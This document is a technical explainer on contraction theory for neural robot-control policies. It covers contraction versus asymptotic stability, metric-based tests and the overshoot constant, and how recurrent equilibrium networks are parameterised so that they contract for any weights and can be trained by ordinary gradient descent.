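# Contractive neural policies for robot control: stability for any parameter setting and unconstrained training

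## What does it mean for a robot policy to contract?

A contractive policy is a learned rule for moving a robot in which any two motions it generates converge exponentially fast, wherever they start. The property comes from contraction theory, a branch of control theory, and roboticists want it mainly for robots that learn by imitation. Some neural networks are contractive for every setting of their weights, so ordinary gradient descent can train them without a stability constraint.

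In imitation learning, a person guides a robot arm through a task a few times while sensors record its position over time, and a neural network learns to reproduce the motion. When the arm later works alone, someone may bump it. *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems* (Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, 2024) starts with such a case, in which an arm that has learned to trace a sine wave is pushed off the curve. The goal is for the arm to keep tracing something close to the same wave from its new position.

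The robot's state $x$ is a list of numbers, such as its joint angles or the position of its gripper. A policy is the learned rule that turns the state into the next planned state or the next command. A common form is a differential equation, $\dot{x} = f(x)$, where the network $f$ assigns a velocity to every state. This is a dynamical system, meaning that the present state determines all later motion. Following the velocities from a chosen start gives a trajectory, which is called a rollout when a policy generates it. An equilibrium is a state where $f(x) = 0$, so a robot placed there stays there. For an imitation policy, the equilibrium should be the end of the task.

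The push takes the arm to an out-of-sample state, one that no demonstration contains. The training data do not directly constrain $f$ there, so the network extrapolates. *Contractive Dynamical Imitation Policies for Efficient Out-of-Sample Recovery* (Abyaneh, Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) shows some rollouts of a plain imitation policy wandering away from the target when they start from such states. The paper's contractive policy plans states, and a separate low-level controller turns the plan into joint torques or velocities. Contraction is therefore a property of the plan and does not by itself guarantee that the physical robot follows it.

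### Reaching the goal and keeping to the path

The older remedy is asymptotic stability, which means that every rollout ends at the same equilibrium, wherever it starts. This is enough for a gripper that only has to reach a shelf. However, a stable policy may take a displaced arm to the goal by any route. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues point out that stability is insufficient for flexible manufacturing or work alongside people, where the route also matters.

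Contraction compares rollouts with each other instead of with the goal. Take any two starting states and call the resulting trajectories $x^a$ and $x^b$. The policy contracts if there are constants $K$ and $\gamma > 0$ such that, for every such pair and every later time $t$,

$$\|x^a(t) - x^b(t)\| \le K e^{-\gamma t}\, \|x^a(0) - x^b(0)\|.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is the contraction rate, in units of one over time. The overshoot constant $K$ is at least 1 and limits how far the trajectories may separate before they converge. Suppose a push displaces the arm by 10 cm and $\gamma$ is 2 per second. With $K = 1$, the gap to the undisturbed rollout is at most 1.4 cm after one second. With $K = 3$, the gap may still be 4.1 cm at that time, and it may have exceeded 10 cm earlier.

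The definition mentions only starting states, but it also covers pushes, because the arm's state when a push ends can be treated as a new starting state. The displaced rollout then approaches the rollout that would have happened without the push. That undisturbed rollout lies near the demonstration only if training went well, so the distance from the demonstrated path is at most the training error plus a gap that decays. The decay also has to be fast relative to the task. If the demonstrated motion lasts three seconds and $\gamma$ is 0.2 per second, the bound still allows more than half of the displacement to remain when the motion ends, and the arm may well have taken a different path to the goal.

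How far apart can stability and contraction be? Tsukamoto, Chung and Slotine (2021), in *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control*, separate them with a small system in two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_1 x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = -x_2 - x_1^2.$$

The distance to the origin obeys $\|x(t)\| = e^{-t}\|x(0)\|$ exactly, because the terms $x_1 x_2$ and $-x_1^2$ only rotate the state around the origin. Every trajectory therefore converges to the origin exponentially. Suppose the origin is the goal, with distances in centimetres and time in seconds. A robot that starts 10 cm directly above the goal moves straight down and is 1 cm above it after 2.3 seconds. A second robot, which starts 0.1 mm to the right of the first, is also 1 cm from the goal by then, but it has swung round and is almost directly below the goal. The robots are now about 19 mm apart, nearly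 two hundred times their initial separation. This gap closes again only because both robots are converging to the same point.

A very small sideways gap at starting height $h$ grows by a factor of $e^{h-1}/h$ over the first $\ln h$ seconds, and that factor has no upper limit as $h$ increases. So no choice of $K$ and $\gamma$ works for the whole plane, and the system does not contract even though it is stable everywhere.

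A stable system that doesn't contract over its whole state space can still contract on a bounded region, which is easy to miss in the robotics papers. *Computation and verification of contraction metrics for exponentially stable equilibria* (2019) gives a converse theorem showing that a sufficiently smooth system with an exponentially stable equilibrium contracts, under a suitable measure of distance, on any compact part of the equilibrium's basin of attraction (the set of states from which trajectories reach it). The two-variable system therefore does contract on a disc of radius 10, with a $K$ above 800. Since a real arm has a bounded workspace, the word "contractive" alone separates a policy from an exponentially stable one much less sharply than the usual pictures suggest, in which the stable rollout wanders and the contractive one stays close to the expert's path. The difference between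 the two lies mostly in constants such as $K$.

### A test that looks at one state at a time

Nobody can check the definition by comparing all pairs of trajectories. In 1998, Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine gave contraction theory its modern form with a test that needs only the derivatives of $f$. Bullo, Coogan and colleagues trace the idea further back, to Banach's work on fixed points and later stability results by Demidovich and Krasovskii, in *Advances in Contraction Theory for Robust Optimization, Control, and Neural Computation*.

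Consider two trajectories separated by an infinitesimal gap $\delta x$. Their velocities differ by $J(x)\,\delta x$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $f$: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ measures how the $i$th velocity changes with the $j$th state variable. The squared length of the gap then changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(\delta x^\top \delta x\right) = 2\,\delta x^\top J(x)\,\delta x = \delta x^\top \left(J(x) + J(x)^\top\right)\delta x.$$

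Only the symmetric part of the Jacobian, $\tfrac12(J + J^\top)$, affects the length. The remainder of $J$ turns the gap without stretching it. Now suppose that at every state the symmetric part lies below $-\gamma I$, meaning that all its eigenvalues are $-\gamma$ or less:

$$\tfrac12\left(J(x) + J(x)^\top\right) \preceq -\gamma I.$$

Then the squared gap shrinks at a rate of at least $2\gamma$, and the gap itself at a rate of at least $\gamma$.

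The condition on derivatives at single states also bounds the distance between trajectories that start far apart. Suppose every point on the straight line between two starting states follows its own trajectory. The line bends as it moves, but each small piece of it shrinks, so after time $t$ its length is at most $e^{-\gamma t}$ times its initial length. The two trajectories are the ends of this curve, so the distance between them is at most its length. The definition therefore holds with $K = 1$, provided that the derivative condition holds everywhere the curve passes.

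In the two-variable system above, the Jacobian at a point straight above the goal is diagonal, with entries $-1 + x_2$ and $-1$. At a height of 10 cm the first entry is 9, so a sideways gap initially grows at 9 times its own size per second.

### Choosing how to measure distance

A weakness of the test is that its result depends on the units. The same robot may fail if one joint is recorded in degrees and another in radians, but pass if both use the same unit. The remedy is to include the measure of distance in the search.

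A metric $P$ is a symmetric positive definite matrix, one for which $\delta x^\top P\,\delta x$ is positive for every nonzero $\delta x$. The square root of that quantity is a weighted length, which counts some directions of the state space more heavily than others. Repeating the calculation with the weighted length gives the condition

$$P J(x) + J(x)^\top P \preceq -2\gamma P,$$

and with $P = I$ this is the earlier test again.

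The weighted distance now shrinks from the first instant. An engineer with a ruler wants the ordinary distance, though, and the conversion costs something each way. If $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of $P$, the weighted length of a gap lies between $\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}$ times its ordinary length. Converting to the weighted length at the start and back at time $t$ gives

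$$K = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}},$$

the square root of the condition number of $P$. So $K$ is the price of a lopsided metric. A search for $P$ that cares only about passing the test may return a matrix with a condition number in the millions, and then the resulting guarantee is true and of no use to anyone standing near the arm.

The metric may also vary from state to state. For a metric $P(x)$ the condition gains a term for how the metric itself changes along the motion:

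$$\dot{P} + P J + J^\top P \preceq -2\gamma P.$$

The eigenvalues of $P(x)$ must also stay between two positive limits over the whole state space, and the square root of the ratio of those limits replaces $K$. *Control Contraction Metrics* (Manchester and Slotine, 2015) uses the same two limits to bound the overshoot of controllers designed from such metrics.

Tsukamoto and colleagues state that, when the metric may depend on state and time, a system that satisfies the condition contracts, and any system whose gaps all shrink exponentially has a metric that satisfies it. With one constant $P$, satisfying the condition still guarantees contraction, but a policy that fails it for every constant matrix may also contract. Letting the metric vary can matter in practice too. *ContractionPPO* (2026), which trains a robot's policy by reinforcement learning together with a learned contraction metric,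 performed poorly when a fixed metric replaced the learned one.

Some papers on contractive policies define contraction more strictly than others. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues define it by the Jacobian test with the identity metric, so their networks have $K = 1$ in the space where the dynamics run. Abyaneh and colleagues use the inequality between trajectories, which allows any $K$. Every system that meets the first definition also meets the second, but some systems, even linear ones, meet only the second.

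### A linear example

Take $\dot{x} = Ax$ with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both eigenvalues of $A$ are $-1$, so every trajectory converges to the origin. For a linear system the Jacobian is $A$, and its symmetric part, with $-1$ on the diagonal and $5$ off the diagonal, has eigenvalues $4$ and $-6$. Because one is positive, the distance between some trajectories grows at first, at a rate of up to $4$, so the test with ordinary distance fails.

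The entry 10 causes this. Suppose two trajectories agree in the first coordinate and differ by 1 cm in the second. The gap in the second coordinate decays as $e^{-t}$, but it also produces a gap in the first, which follows $10\,t\,e^{-t}$. This gap grows from zero to 3.7 cm at $t = 1$, then decays.

Now let a gap in the second coordinate count eleven times as much as one in the first, which is the metric $P = \mathrm{diag}(1, 121)$. For a rate of $\gamma = 0.5$ the condition requires $PA + A^\top P + P$ to be negative definite. Written out, the matrix is

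$$PA + A^\top P + P = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ 10 & -121 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has negative diagonal entries and a positive determinant, $121 - 100 = 21$, so the condition holds. Under the new measure, the initial gap of 1 cm has length 11, and this length shrinks even while the first coordinate grows to 3.7. Changing back to ordinary distance gives $K = \sqrt{121} = 11$.

The true worst case for this system, meaning the largest possible ratio of the gap at time $t$ to the initial gap, is $e^{-t}\left(5t + \sqrt{25t^2 + 1}\right)$. It compares with the bound as follows.

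| Time | True worst-case factor | Bound, $11\,e^{-0.5t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 6.67 |
| 2 | 2.71 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.0045 | 0.074 |

The true factor peaks at about 3.72, just before $t = 1$, so the bound of 11 overstates the greatest separation threefold. By $t = 10$ it overstates the remaining gap sixteenfold, because the real decay is nearly as fast as $e^{-t}$ and the metric guarantees only half that rate. Some of this slack is unavoidable, because with $\gamma$ fixed at 0.5, $K$ must be at least about 7.4 for the inequality to hold at all times. The rest comes from the choice of metric.

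A larger weight raises both the certified rate and $K$. If the second coordinate counts $p$ times as much as the first, the metric certifies a rate of $1 - 5/p$ with $K = p$, so a weight of 5 or less gives no positive rate. The weight of 11 certifies a rate of about 0.545, slightly more than the 0.5 used above, and a weight of 50 certifies 0.9 with $K = 50$. No metric reaches a rate of 1, since the factor $t$ in $10\,t\,e^{-t}$ eventually outgrows any constant. A contraction rate is therefore hard to interpret without its $K$, and two papers that report different rates for similar policies may be describing the same behaviour in different metrics.

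### What follows from contraction

An unforced contracting system, one with no outside input, has exactly one equilibrium. It cannot have two, because each would be a trajectory that stands still, and the distance between them would never shrink. It has at least one because every rollout slows down and converges to a point. A rollout and a copy of itself that started a moment earlier are both trajectories of the same system, so the gap between them shrinks exponentially. Dividing the gap by the head start and letting the head start go to zero shows that the speed at time $t$ is at most $K e^{-\gamma t}$ times the initial speed. The rollout therefore travels a finite distance and converges to a point where the velocity is zero. *Computation and verification of contraction metrics* has the matching local result for a system that contracts only on a compact, connected region that trajectories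 never leave. The region contains exactly one equilibrium, and every trajectory in the region converges to it.

Contraction guarantees that an unforced robot policy is stable and converges to a single equilibrium from any starting state. It does not guarantee that this equilibrium is at the goal, so either training or the design of the network has to put it there. Because the policy always settles at the same point, it cannot wipe a table in endless circles, or settle at either of two bins depending on where it starts.

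Many policies also receive an input $u$, such as a target position or a sensor reading, so that $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$. The definition then compares two trajectories that receive the same input over time. Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021), in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning*, state it in discrete time, where the distance between the trajectories is at most $K\rho^t$ after $t$ steps and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. The influence of the starting states fades, so eventually the shared input alone determines where both trajectories go.

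Bounded motion does not imply contraction, which rules out chaos. A double pendulum never exceeds its initial energy, yet it moves chaotically after a large initial swing. A standard recurrent neural network, which feeds its own state back into itself at each step, can also be chaotic. Its activation functions confine the state to a fixed interval, but Manchester and colleagues note that nearby trajectories can rapidly diverge inside that interval.

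Contraction under an input does not imply bounded motion. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example $\dot{x} = -x + e^t$, which contracts at rate 1 with $K = 1$ even though all its solutions go to infinity. A contracting policy will likewise follow a bad input from any starting state. The inequality also does not cover two arms whose sensors give different readings, because they receive different inputs.

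Manchester and colleagues observe that, for linear systems, stability of the unforced system and convergence of all trajectories under a shared input are the same property, because the gap between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the unforced state. This is why the linear example had to contract in some metric, and why people used to linear systems tend to treat the two ideas as one.

A contracting system still contracts after a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse (a diffeomorphism), provided the metric changes too. Let $y = \psi(x)$ be such a change, with Jacobian $\Psi$. A small gap $\delta x$ becomes $\delta y = \Psi\,\delta x$, and the metric becomes $\Psi^{-\top} P\, \Psi^{-1}$. The gap's weighted length is then the same in both coordinate systems, so it shrinks at the same rate $\gamma$. Manchester and Slotine prove the corresponding result for their control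 metrics. Both imitation methods described here depend on this invariance. They run simple contracting dynamics in a latent state inside the network, then use an invertible map to convert the result to the robot's own coordinates.

A smooth invertible map preserves the contraction rate if the metric changes along with it, but a finite $K$ in ordinary distance survives only if the map's stretching is limited. Manchester and Slotine state this requirement as bounds on the singular values of $\Psi$, which are the factors by which it stretches or squeezes different directions. For example, the one-variable system $\dot{x} = -x$ contracts at rate 1. Setting $y = \operatorname{arcsinh}(x)$, which squeezes large values roughly as a logarithm does, turns it into $\dot{y} = -\tanh(y)$. Far from the goal, $\tanh(y)$ is almost 1, so two robots on the same side approach the goal at nearly the same constant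 speed, and the distance between them hardly changes until the leader gets close. The further out they start, the longer this lasts, so no single choice of $K$ and rate works for all starts, although distance in the transformed metric still shrinks at rate 1. If the trajectories stay in a bounded region, there is a finite $K$ that depends on the map, because a smooth invertible map can stretch only so much there.

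Because a change of coordinates preserves contraction, some stable policies that compete with contractive ones can themselves be contractive. Abyaneh and colleagues describe one family of stable policies as a simple stable system passed through a learned diffeomorphism. If the simple system is linear and exponentially stable, it contracts, and the resulting policy also contracts in the transformed metric. The policy they tested from this family reached the target from unfamiliar starts but strayed well away from the demonstrations. If its underlying system was linear and exponentially stable, the policy was contractive but had poor constants.

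## How can a network contract whatever its weights are?

An ordinary neural network contracts for some weights and not for others. Training changes the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network reproduces the data, but a low loss does not imply contraction. Even a model that fits the data very closely can lack a property of the system that produced them. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (Sivaranjani, Shi and colleagues, 2025) fitted a linear model to exact data from a passive system, which is one that cannot release more energy than it has received. The model matched the test data to 99.6%, but it was not passive.

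The alternative is to compute the weights from a formula that can only produce contracting networks. One variable is enough to show the idea. The system $\dot{x} = -ax$ contracts at rate $a$. Suppose a designer needs a rate of at least $\gamma$. If training adjusts $a$ directly, any step may push it below $\gamma$, and something then has to push it back. Now write the same system as

$$\dot{x} = -(\gamma + s^2)\,x$$

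and train $s$ instead. Every real $s$ gives a rate of $\gamma$ or more, so gradient descent can move $s$ anywhere. The formula also leaves out nothing useful, because every rate from $\gamma$ upwards corresponds to some $s$.

This is a direct parameterisation, a smooth map from unrestricted numbers to network weights that always have the wanted property. *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2021) uses the term for any model whose parameters may take any value in $\mathbb{R}^N$. The training algorithm adjusts only the free numbers, here $s$, and the map turns them into weights.

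### From one number to a matrix

With several state variables the condition falls on a matrix, and the matrices that satisfy it form an awkward set. Manchester and colleagues give an example in discrete time, where a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$ is stable if all eigenvalues of $A$ have magnitude below 1. Take

$$A_a = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

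Each system's largest eigenvalue is 0.5, so both are stable. Their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable. A training run that moves in a straight line from one stable model towards another can therefore pass through unstable ones.

Squaring still works if we apply it to the right matrix. For any real matrix $X$, the product $X^\top X$ is positive semidefinite because $z^\top X^\top X z = \|Xz\|^2 \ge 0$ for every vector $z$. Adding $\epsilon I$ for a small $\epsilon > 0$ makes it positive definite.

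For the linear system $\dot{x} = Ax$, contraction at rate $\gamma$ in the metric $P$ requires $PA + A^\top P \preceq -2\gamma P$. Both $P$ and $A$ are unknown during training, and their product makes the condition hard to handle. So treat the product as a single unknown, $Y = PA$. It is now enough that

$$-Y - Y^\top - 2\gamma P = H$$

for some positive definite $H$. Choose $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$ and $P = X_P^\top X_P + \epsilon_P I$ from free matrices $X$ and $X_P$, set

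$$Y = -\tfrac12\left(H + 2\gamma P + Y_1 - Y_1^\top\right),$$

and recover $A = P^{-1}Y$. The matrix $Y_1$ is also free. The difference $Y_1 - Y_1^\top$ cancels when $Y$ is added to its transpose, so it has no effect on the condition, but it lets the system rotate as well as shrink. Whatever values the free matrices take, the resulting $A$ contracts at rate $\gamma$ or faster.

### The recurrent equilibrium network

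A linear system cannot reproduce a curved demonstration very well, so the network also needs nonlinear activation functions. A recurrent equilibrium network (REN) is a linear dynamical system in feedback with a set of activation functions. Revay and colleagues introduced it in discrete time. Martinelli, Galimberti and colleagues (2023), in *Unconstrained Parametrization of Dissipative and Contracting Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, built the continuous-time version:

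$$\begin{aligned}
\dot{x} &= Ax + B_1 w + B_2 u + b_x, \\
v &= C_1 x + D_{11} w + D_{12} u + b_v, \qquad w = \sigma(v), \\
y &= C_2 x + D_{21} w + D_{22} u + b_y.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $x$ is the vector of $n$ state variables, which is the latent state in an imitation policy. The vectors $v$ and $w$ are the inputs and outputs of $q$ neurons, $u$ is an external input, and $y$ is the output. The function $\sigma$ acts on each neuron separately, and the three vectors $b$ are constant offsets.

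The matrix $D_{11}$ feeds the outputs of neurons into other neurons at the same instant. Martinelli and colleagues require it to be strictly lower triangular, so each neuron receives only the outputs of neurons earlier in the list, and a computer can evaluate the neurons in order. If the entries below the diagonal are the weight matrices of successive layers, the $q$ neurons form an ordinary deep network inside the REN's differential equation.

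The proof of contraction needs one fact about the activation function, which is that its slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1:

$$0 \le \frac{\sigma(a) - \sigma(b)}{a - b} \le 1 \quad \text{for } a \ne b.$$

The common choices satisfy this, including tanh, the logistic function and ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise.

The lower limit of 0 matters because slopes in $[0,1]$ permit a strictly larger set of weights than slopes in $[-1,1]$ (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026, *Contracting Neural Networks*). For a single neuron, $\dot{x} = -x + \sigma(Wx)$, the slope of the right-hand side is $-1$ plus $W$ times the slope of $\sigma$. If the slope of $\sigma$ can be anything from $-1$ to $1$, a contraction rate of $\gamma$ requires $W$ to lie between $-(1-\gamma)$ and $1-\gamma$. If $\sigma$ never decreases, a negative $W$ cannot slow convergence,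 so every $W$ up to $1-\gamma$ is allowed.

### The matrix inequality and its proof

A REN contracts at rate $\gamma$ if there are a positive definite matrix $P$ and a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ with positive entries such that

$$\begin{pmatrix} -A^\top P - PA - 2\gamma P & -C_1^\top \Lambda - P B_1 \\ -\Lambda C_1 - B_1^\top P & W \end{pmatrix} \succ 0, \qquad W = 2\Lambda - \Lambda D_{11} - D_{11}^\top \Lambda.$$

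The upper-left block repeats the linear condition. The lower-right block involves only the neurons, and the other two blocks limit how strongly the state and the neurons affect each other.

To prove it, take two trajectories under the same input and write $\Delta x$, $\Delta v$ and $\Delta w$ for the differences between them. The input and the offsets cancel, which leaves

$$\Delta\dot{x} = A\,\Delta x + B_1 \Delta w, \qquad \Delta v = C_1 \Delta x + D_{11}\Delta w.$$

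By the slope limit, each $\Delta w_i$ is some fraction between 0 and 1 of $\Delta v_i$, so the product $\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i)$ is never negative. Adding these products with the positive weights in $\Lambda$ gives

$$\Gamma = 2\,\Delta w^\top \Lambda\,(\Delta v - \Delta w) \ge 0.$$

Let $V = \Delta x^\top P\,\Delta x$ be the squared weighted distance. Multiplying the matrix inequality on both sides by the stacked vector $(\Delta x, \Delta w)$ and collecting terms turns its left side into exactly $-\dot{V} - 2\gamma V - \Gamma$. This cannot be negative, so

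$$\dot{V} \le -2\gamma V - \Gamma \le -2\gamma V.$$

Hence $V$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\gamma t}$, and the weighted distance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\gamma t}$. For the ordinary distance, $P$ determines the overshoot constant $K$, as before. The argument holds for trajectories any distance apart, not just infinitesimally close ones, because $P$ is constant and the slope limit applies to any two points.

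Martinelli and colleagues first state the condition without the term $-2\gamma P$, then add it in a remark for designers who want a particular rate. Without the term, the strict inequality still implies contraction at some positive rate, but the designer does not choose that rate. Abyaneh and colleagues, who use this network for their imitation policy, also omit the term but state that the inequality guarantees the rate $\gamma$, which does not follow. Gokhale and colleagues derive a similar condition that includes the term for a closely related class of systems.

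### Computing the weights from free numbers

The construction extends the linear one. Its free numbers are the entries of four matrices: $X$, which is $(n+q) \times (n+q)$; $X_P$ and $Y_1$, which are $n \times n$; and $U$, which is $n \times q$.

1. Form $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$ and $P = X_P^\top X_P + \epsilon_P I$. Split $H$ into blocks $H_{11}$, $H_{12}$, $H_{21}$ and $H_{22}$ that match the blocks of the matrix inequality.
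2. Set $Y = -\tfrac12\left(H_{11} + 2\gamma P + Y_1 - Y_1^\top\right)$ and $Z = -H_{12} - U$.
3. Let $\Lambda$ be half the diagonal of $H_{22}$. Let $L$ be the part of $H_{22}$ strictly below the diagonal, and set $D_{11} = -\Lambda^{-1}L$.
4. Recover $A = P^{-1}Y$, $B_1 = P^{-1}Z$ and $C_1 = \Lambda^{-1}U^\top$.

With these weights, the left side of the matrix inequality equals $H$, which is positive definite by construction. The remaining weights ($B_2$, $C_2$, $D_{12}$, $D_{21}$, $D_{22}$ and the offsets) can take any values because they either cancel from the differences or affect only the output.

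The neuron-to-neuron matrix $D_{11}$ makes this possible. Manchester and colleagues describe an earlier contracting network without it, in which the lower-right block was $2\Lambda$ and so had to be diagonal. A product $X^\top X$ generally has off-diagonal entries, which that network could not represent. In a REN, these entries become connections between neurons.

The construction can produce every network that satisfies the inequality and has a strictly lower triangular $D_{11}$. If $H$ is the left side of such a network's inequality, $U = C_1^\top\Lambda$, and $Y_1 = -PA$, the four steps return the original weights. Fixing $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon_P$ in advance doesn't exclude any of these networks, because multiplying $P$ and $\Lambda$ by the same large number scales up the whole matrix without changing the network. Any loss of flexibility therefore comes from the inequality, not the map.

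Many different parameter settings map to the same network. With four states and five neurons, the sizes Martinelli and colleagues used in their pendulum experiment, the four matrices of free parameters contain 133 numbers, while $A$, $B_1$, $C_1$ and $D_{11}$ contain only 66 weights.

The rate term $2\gamma P$ in step 2 contributes $-\gamma P$ to $Y$, and so $-\gamma I$ to $A$. So a REN with a guaranteed rate $\gamma$ is a REN built without the rate term, plus a term $-\gamma x$ that pulls the state toward zero. An implementation that follows the shorter inequality needs one more line to subtract $\gamma$ from the diagonal of $A$.

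### One state and one neuron

Let $n = q = 1$, with no input and no offsets. Ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$, the choice

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Take $P = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $U = -1$. The matrix $Y_1$ is a single number here, so it cancels. Step 2 gives $Y = -\tfrac12(1 + 1) = -1$ and $Z = -2 + 1 = -1$. The diagonal of $H_{22}$ is 5, so $\Lambda = 2.5$, and $D_{11}$ is zero because one neuron has no predecessors. Then $A = -1$, $B_1 = -1$ and $C_1 = -1/2.5 = -0.4$, and the network is

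$$\dot{x} = -x - \sigma(-0.4x).$$

The slope of the right side is $-1$ plus $0.4$ times the slope of $\sigma$, so it lies between $-1$ and $-0.6$. The neuron can slow convergence, but the rate stays at or above 0.6. With ReLU, the neuron is active only when $x$ is negative, so a trajectory starting at $x = 1$ decays to 0.37 after one unit of time, while one starting at $x = -1$ decays more slowly, to $-0.55$.

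Raising $\gamma$ to 2 changes only $Y$, which becomes $-\tfrac12(1 + 4) = -2.5$. Leaving out the rate term altogether gives $Y = -0.5$.

| Construction | Network | Range of slopes | Slowest possible decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\dot{x} = -x - \sigma(-0.4x)$ | $-1$ to $-0.6$ | 0.6 |
| $\gamma = 2$ | $\dot{x} = -2.5x - \sigma(-0.4x)$ | $-2.5$ to $-2.1$ | 2.1 |
| Rate term missing | $\dot{x} = -0.5x - \sigma(-0.4x)$ | $-0.5$ to $-0.1$ | 0.1 |

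The last network still contracts, but a designer who wanted a rate of 0.5 would be guaranteed only a fifth of that. In the other two rows, the decay rate is 0.1 higher than requested, and training could alter that margin by changing $X$.

The free matrix $U$ determines whether the neurons receive the state. If $U = 0$, then $C_1 = 0$, and without an input the neurons' outputs are constant, so the dynamics are linear plus a constant. Abyaneh and colleagues note in an appendix that $U = 0$ for policies without an input, which, taken literally, would make their policy's latent dynamics linear. Their results suggest that the code does not set $U$ to zero. In a version of the policy without its invertible output layers, enlarging the set of neurons cut the mean squared error on two-dimensional handwriting motions from 0.43 to 0.01, which extra neurons could not have done without receiving the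 state.

### Why ordinary gradient descent is enough

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the loss with respect to every free number. The map from free numbers to weights consists of matrix products, sums, the selection of blocks and two inverses. The inverses always exist, because $\epsilon_P$ keeps $P$ away from singularity and $\epsilon$ keeps the diagonal of $\Lambda$ at or above $\epsilon/2$. Every step is therefore differentiable, and automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule through a program, can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$, $X_P$, $Y_1$ and $U$. Neither the loss nor the training loop has to include anything about contraction.

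Without the map, training would have to enforce the matrix inequality in another way. Martinelli and colleagues point out that this requires solving a semidefinite program many times during training. A semidefinite program is an optimisation problem in which an unknown matrix must stay positive semidefinite, and the computation time rises steeply with the size of the matrix. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, says this approach is often intractable for networks with many states or neurons. With the direct parameterisation, Revay and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, to train models of about 118,000 parameters on vibration measurements from an F-16 fighter.

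Revay and colleagues trace the factorisation $X^\top X$ to the Burer–Monteiro method, which uses it to solve large semidefinite programs. The free numbers in that method generally still have to satisfy nonlinear equations, whereas the REN construction has no such equations.

The guarantee also doesn't depend on how well training goes. Martinelli and colleagues note that the network contracts even if the optimisation stops early. *BoBDeLaN* (2026), which uses a REN inside a robot controller to infer the current operating context, relies on the same property. The network contracts even before training. Revay and colleagues suggest drawing the free numbers at random to generate contracting systems, then fitting only the output equation by least squares.

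For the same reason, the guarantee doesn't ensure that the network has learned the task. When Abyaneh and colleagues gave a policy too few latent states, it still contracted but imitated the demonstrations poorly. After a push, an arm following such a policy would reliably return to the wrong motion.

Unconstrained training lets the free numbers take any values, but it isn't necessarily easy and may not find the best network. In the one-variable system, suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the rate that best fits the data is 5. The loss $(a - 5)^2$ has a single minimum in the rate $a$ and no other flat point. The same loss written in terms of $s$ is $(s^2 - 4)^2$, which has minima at $s = 2$ and $s = -2$ and a peak between them at $s = 0$. The gradient is zero at the peak, so training that starts exactly there never changes $s$.

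The matrix version has the same flat point. At $X = 0$ the derivative of $X^\top X$ is zero in every direction, so the gradient with respect to $X$ is zero for any loss, and training has to start from a nonzero $X$. This point is easy to avoid, but the loss may also have poor local minima. Training a neural network is already a non-convex problem, and the map adds more non-convexity. In *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) therefore treat contraction as a hard requirement and a low cost as a soft one, and do not expect to find a global minimum.

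A more serious gap concerns the overshoot constant. Every setting of the free numbers gives the same guaranteed $\gamma$, but $K$ depends on $P$, which changes during training. Since the map reaches every linear system that contracts faster than $\gamma$, it reaches

$$\dot{x} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & c \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} x$$

at $\gamma = 0.5$ for every $c$. With $c = 10$ this is the earlier linear example, in which a gap of 1 cm produced one of 3.7 cm. With $c = 1000$ the same gap produces one of 3.7 metres, and the system still passes as contracting at the requested rate. The phrase "for any parameter setting" therefore covers the rate but no particular $K$. Fixing $P = I$ would force $K = 1$ in the latent space, but it would exclude every network that needs another metric.

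Shakib also uses the learned $P$ after training, to project the REN onto fewer states so that it can run on limited hardware. Half of the projection can be chosen freely and the other half is computed from $P$. The smaller network then satisfies the contraction condition at the same rate.

### The discrete-time original

The network of Revay and colleagues updates its state in discrete steps. Its equations are the same, except that $x_{t+1}$ replaces $\dot{x}$ and the factor $\rho$ per step replaces the rate $\gamma$. The weights of one version do not carry over to the other. For example, in one variable, $A = 0.5$ halves every gap at each step in discrete time but makes every gap grow as $e^{0.5t}$ in continuous time.

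The discrete condition, in the form that Shakib gives with an explicit rate, is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \rho^2 P & -C_1^\top\Lambda \\ -\Lambda C_1 & W \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} A^\top \\ B_1^\top \end{pmatrix} P \begin{pmatrix} A & B_1 \end{pmatrix} \succ 0.$$

Now $A$ appears on both sides of $P$, so replacing $PA$ with a single unknown no longer removes the difficulty. Revay and colleagues add a redundant invertible matrix $E$ and write the update as $Ex_{t+1} = Fx_t + \dots$, so that $A = E^{-1}F$. This allows a larger matrix condition in which every unknown appears linearly, without enlarging the set of networks. They set the larger matrix equal to $X^\top X + \epsilon I$ and read the weights off its blocks, as in continuous time.

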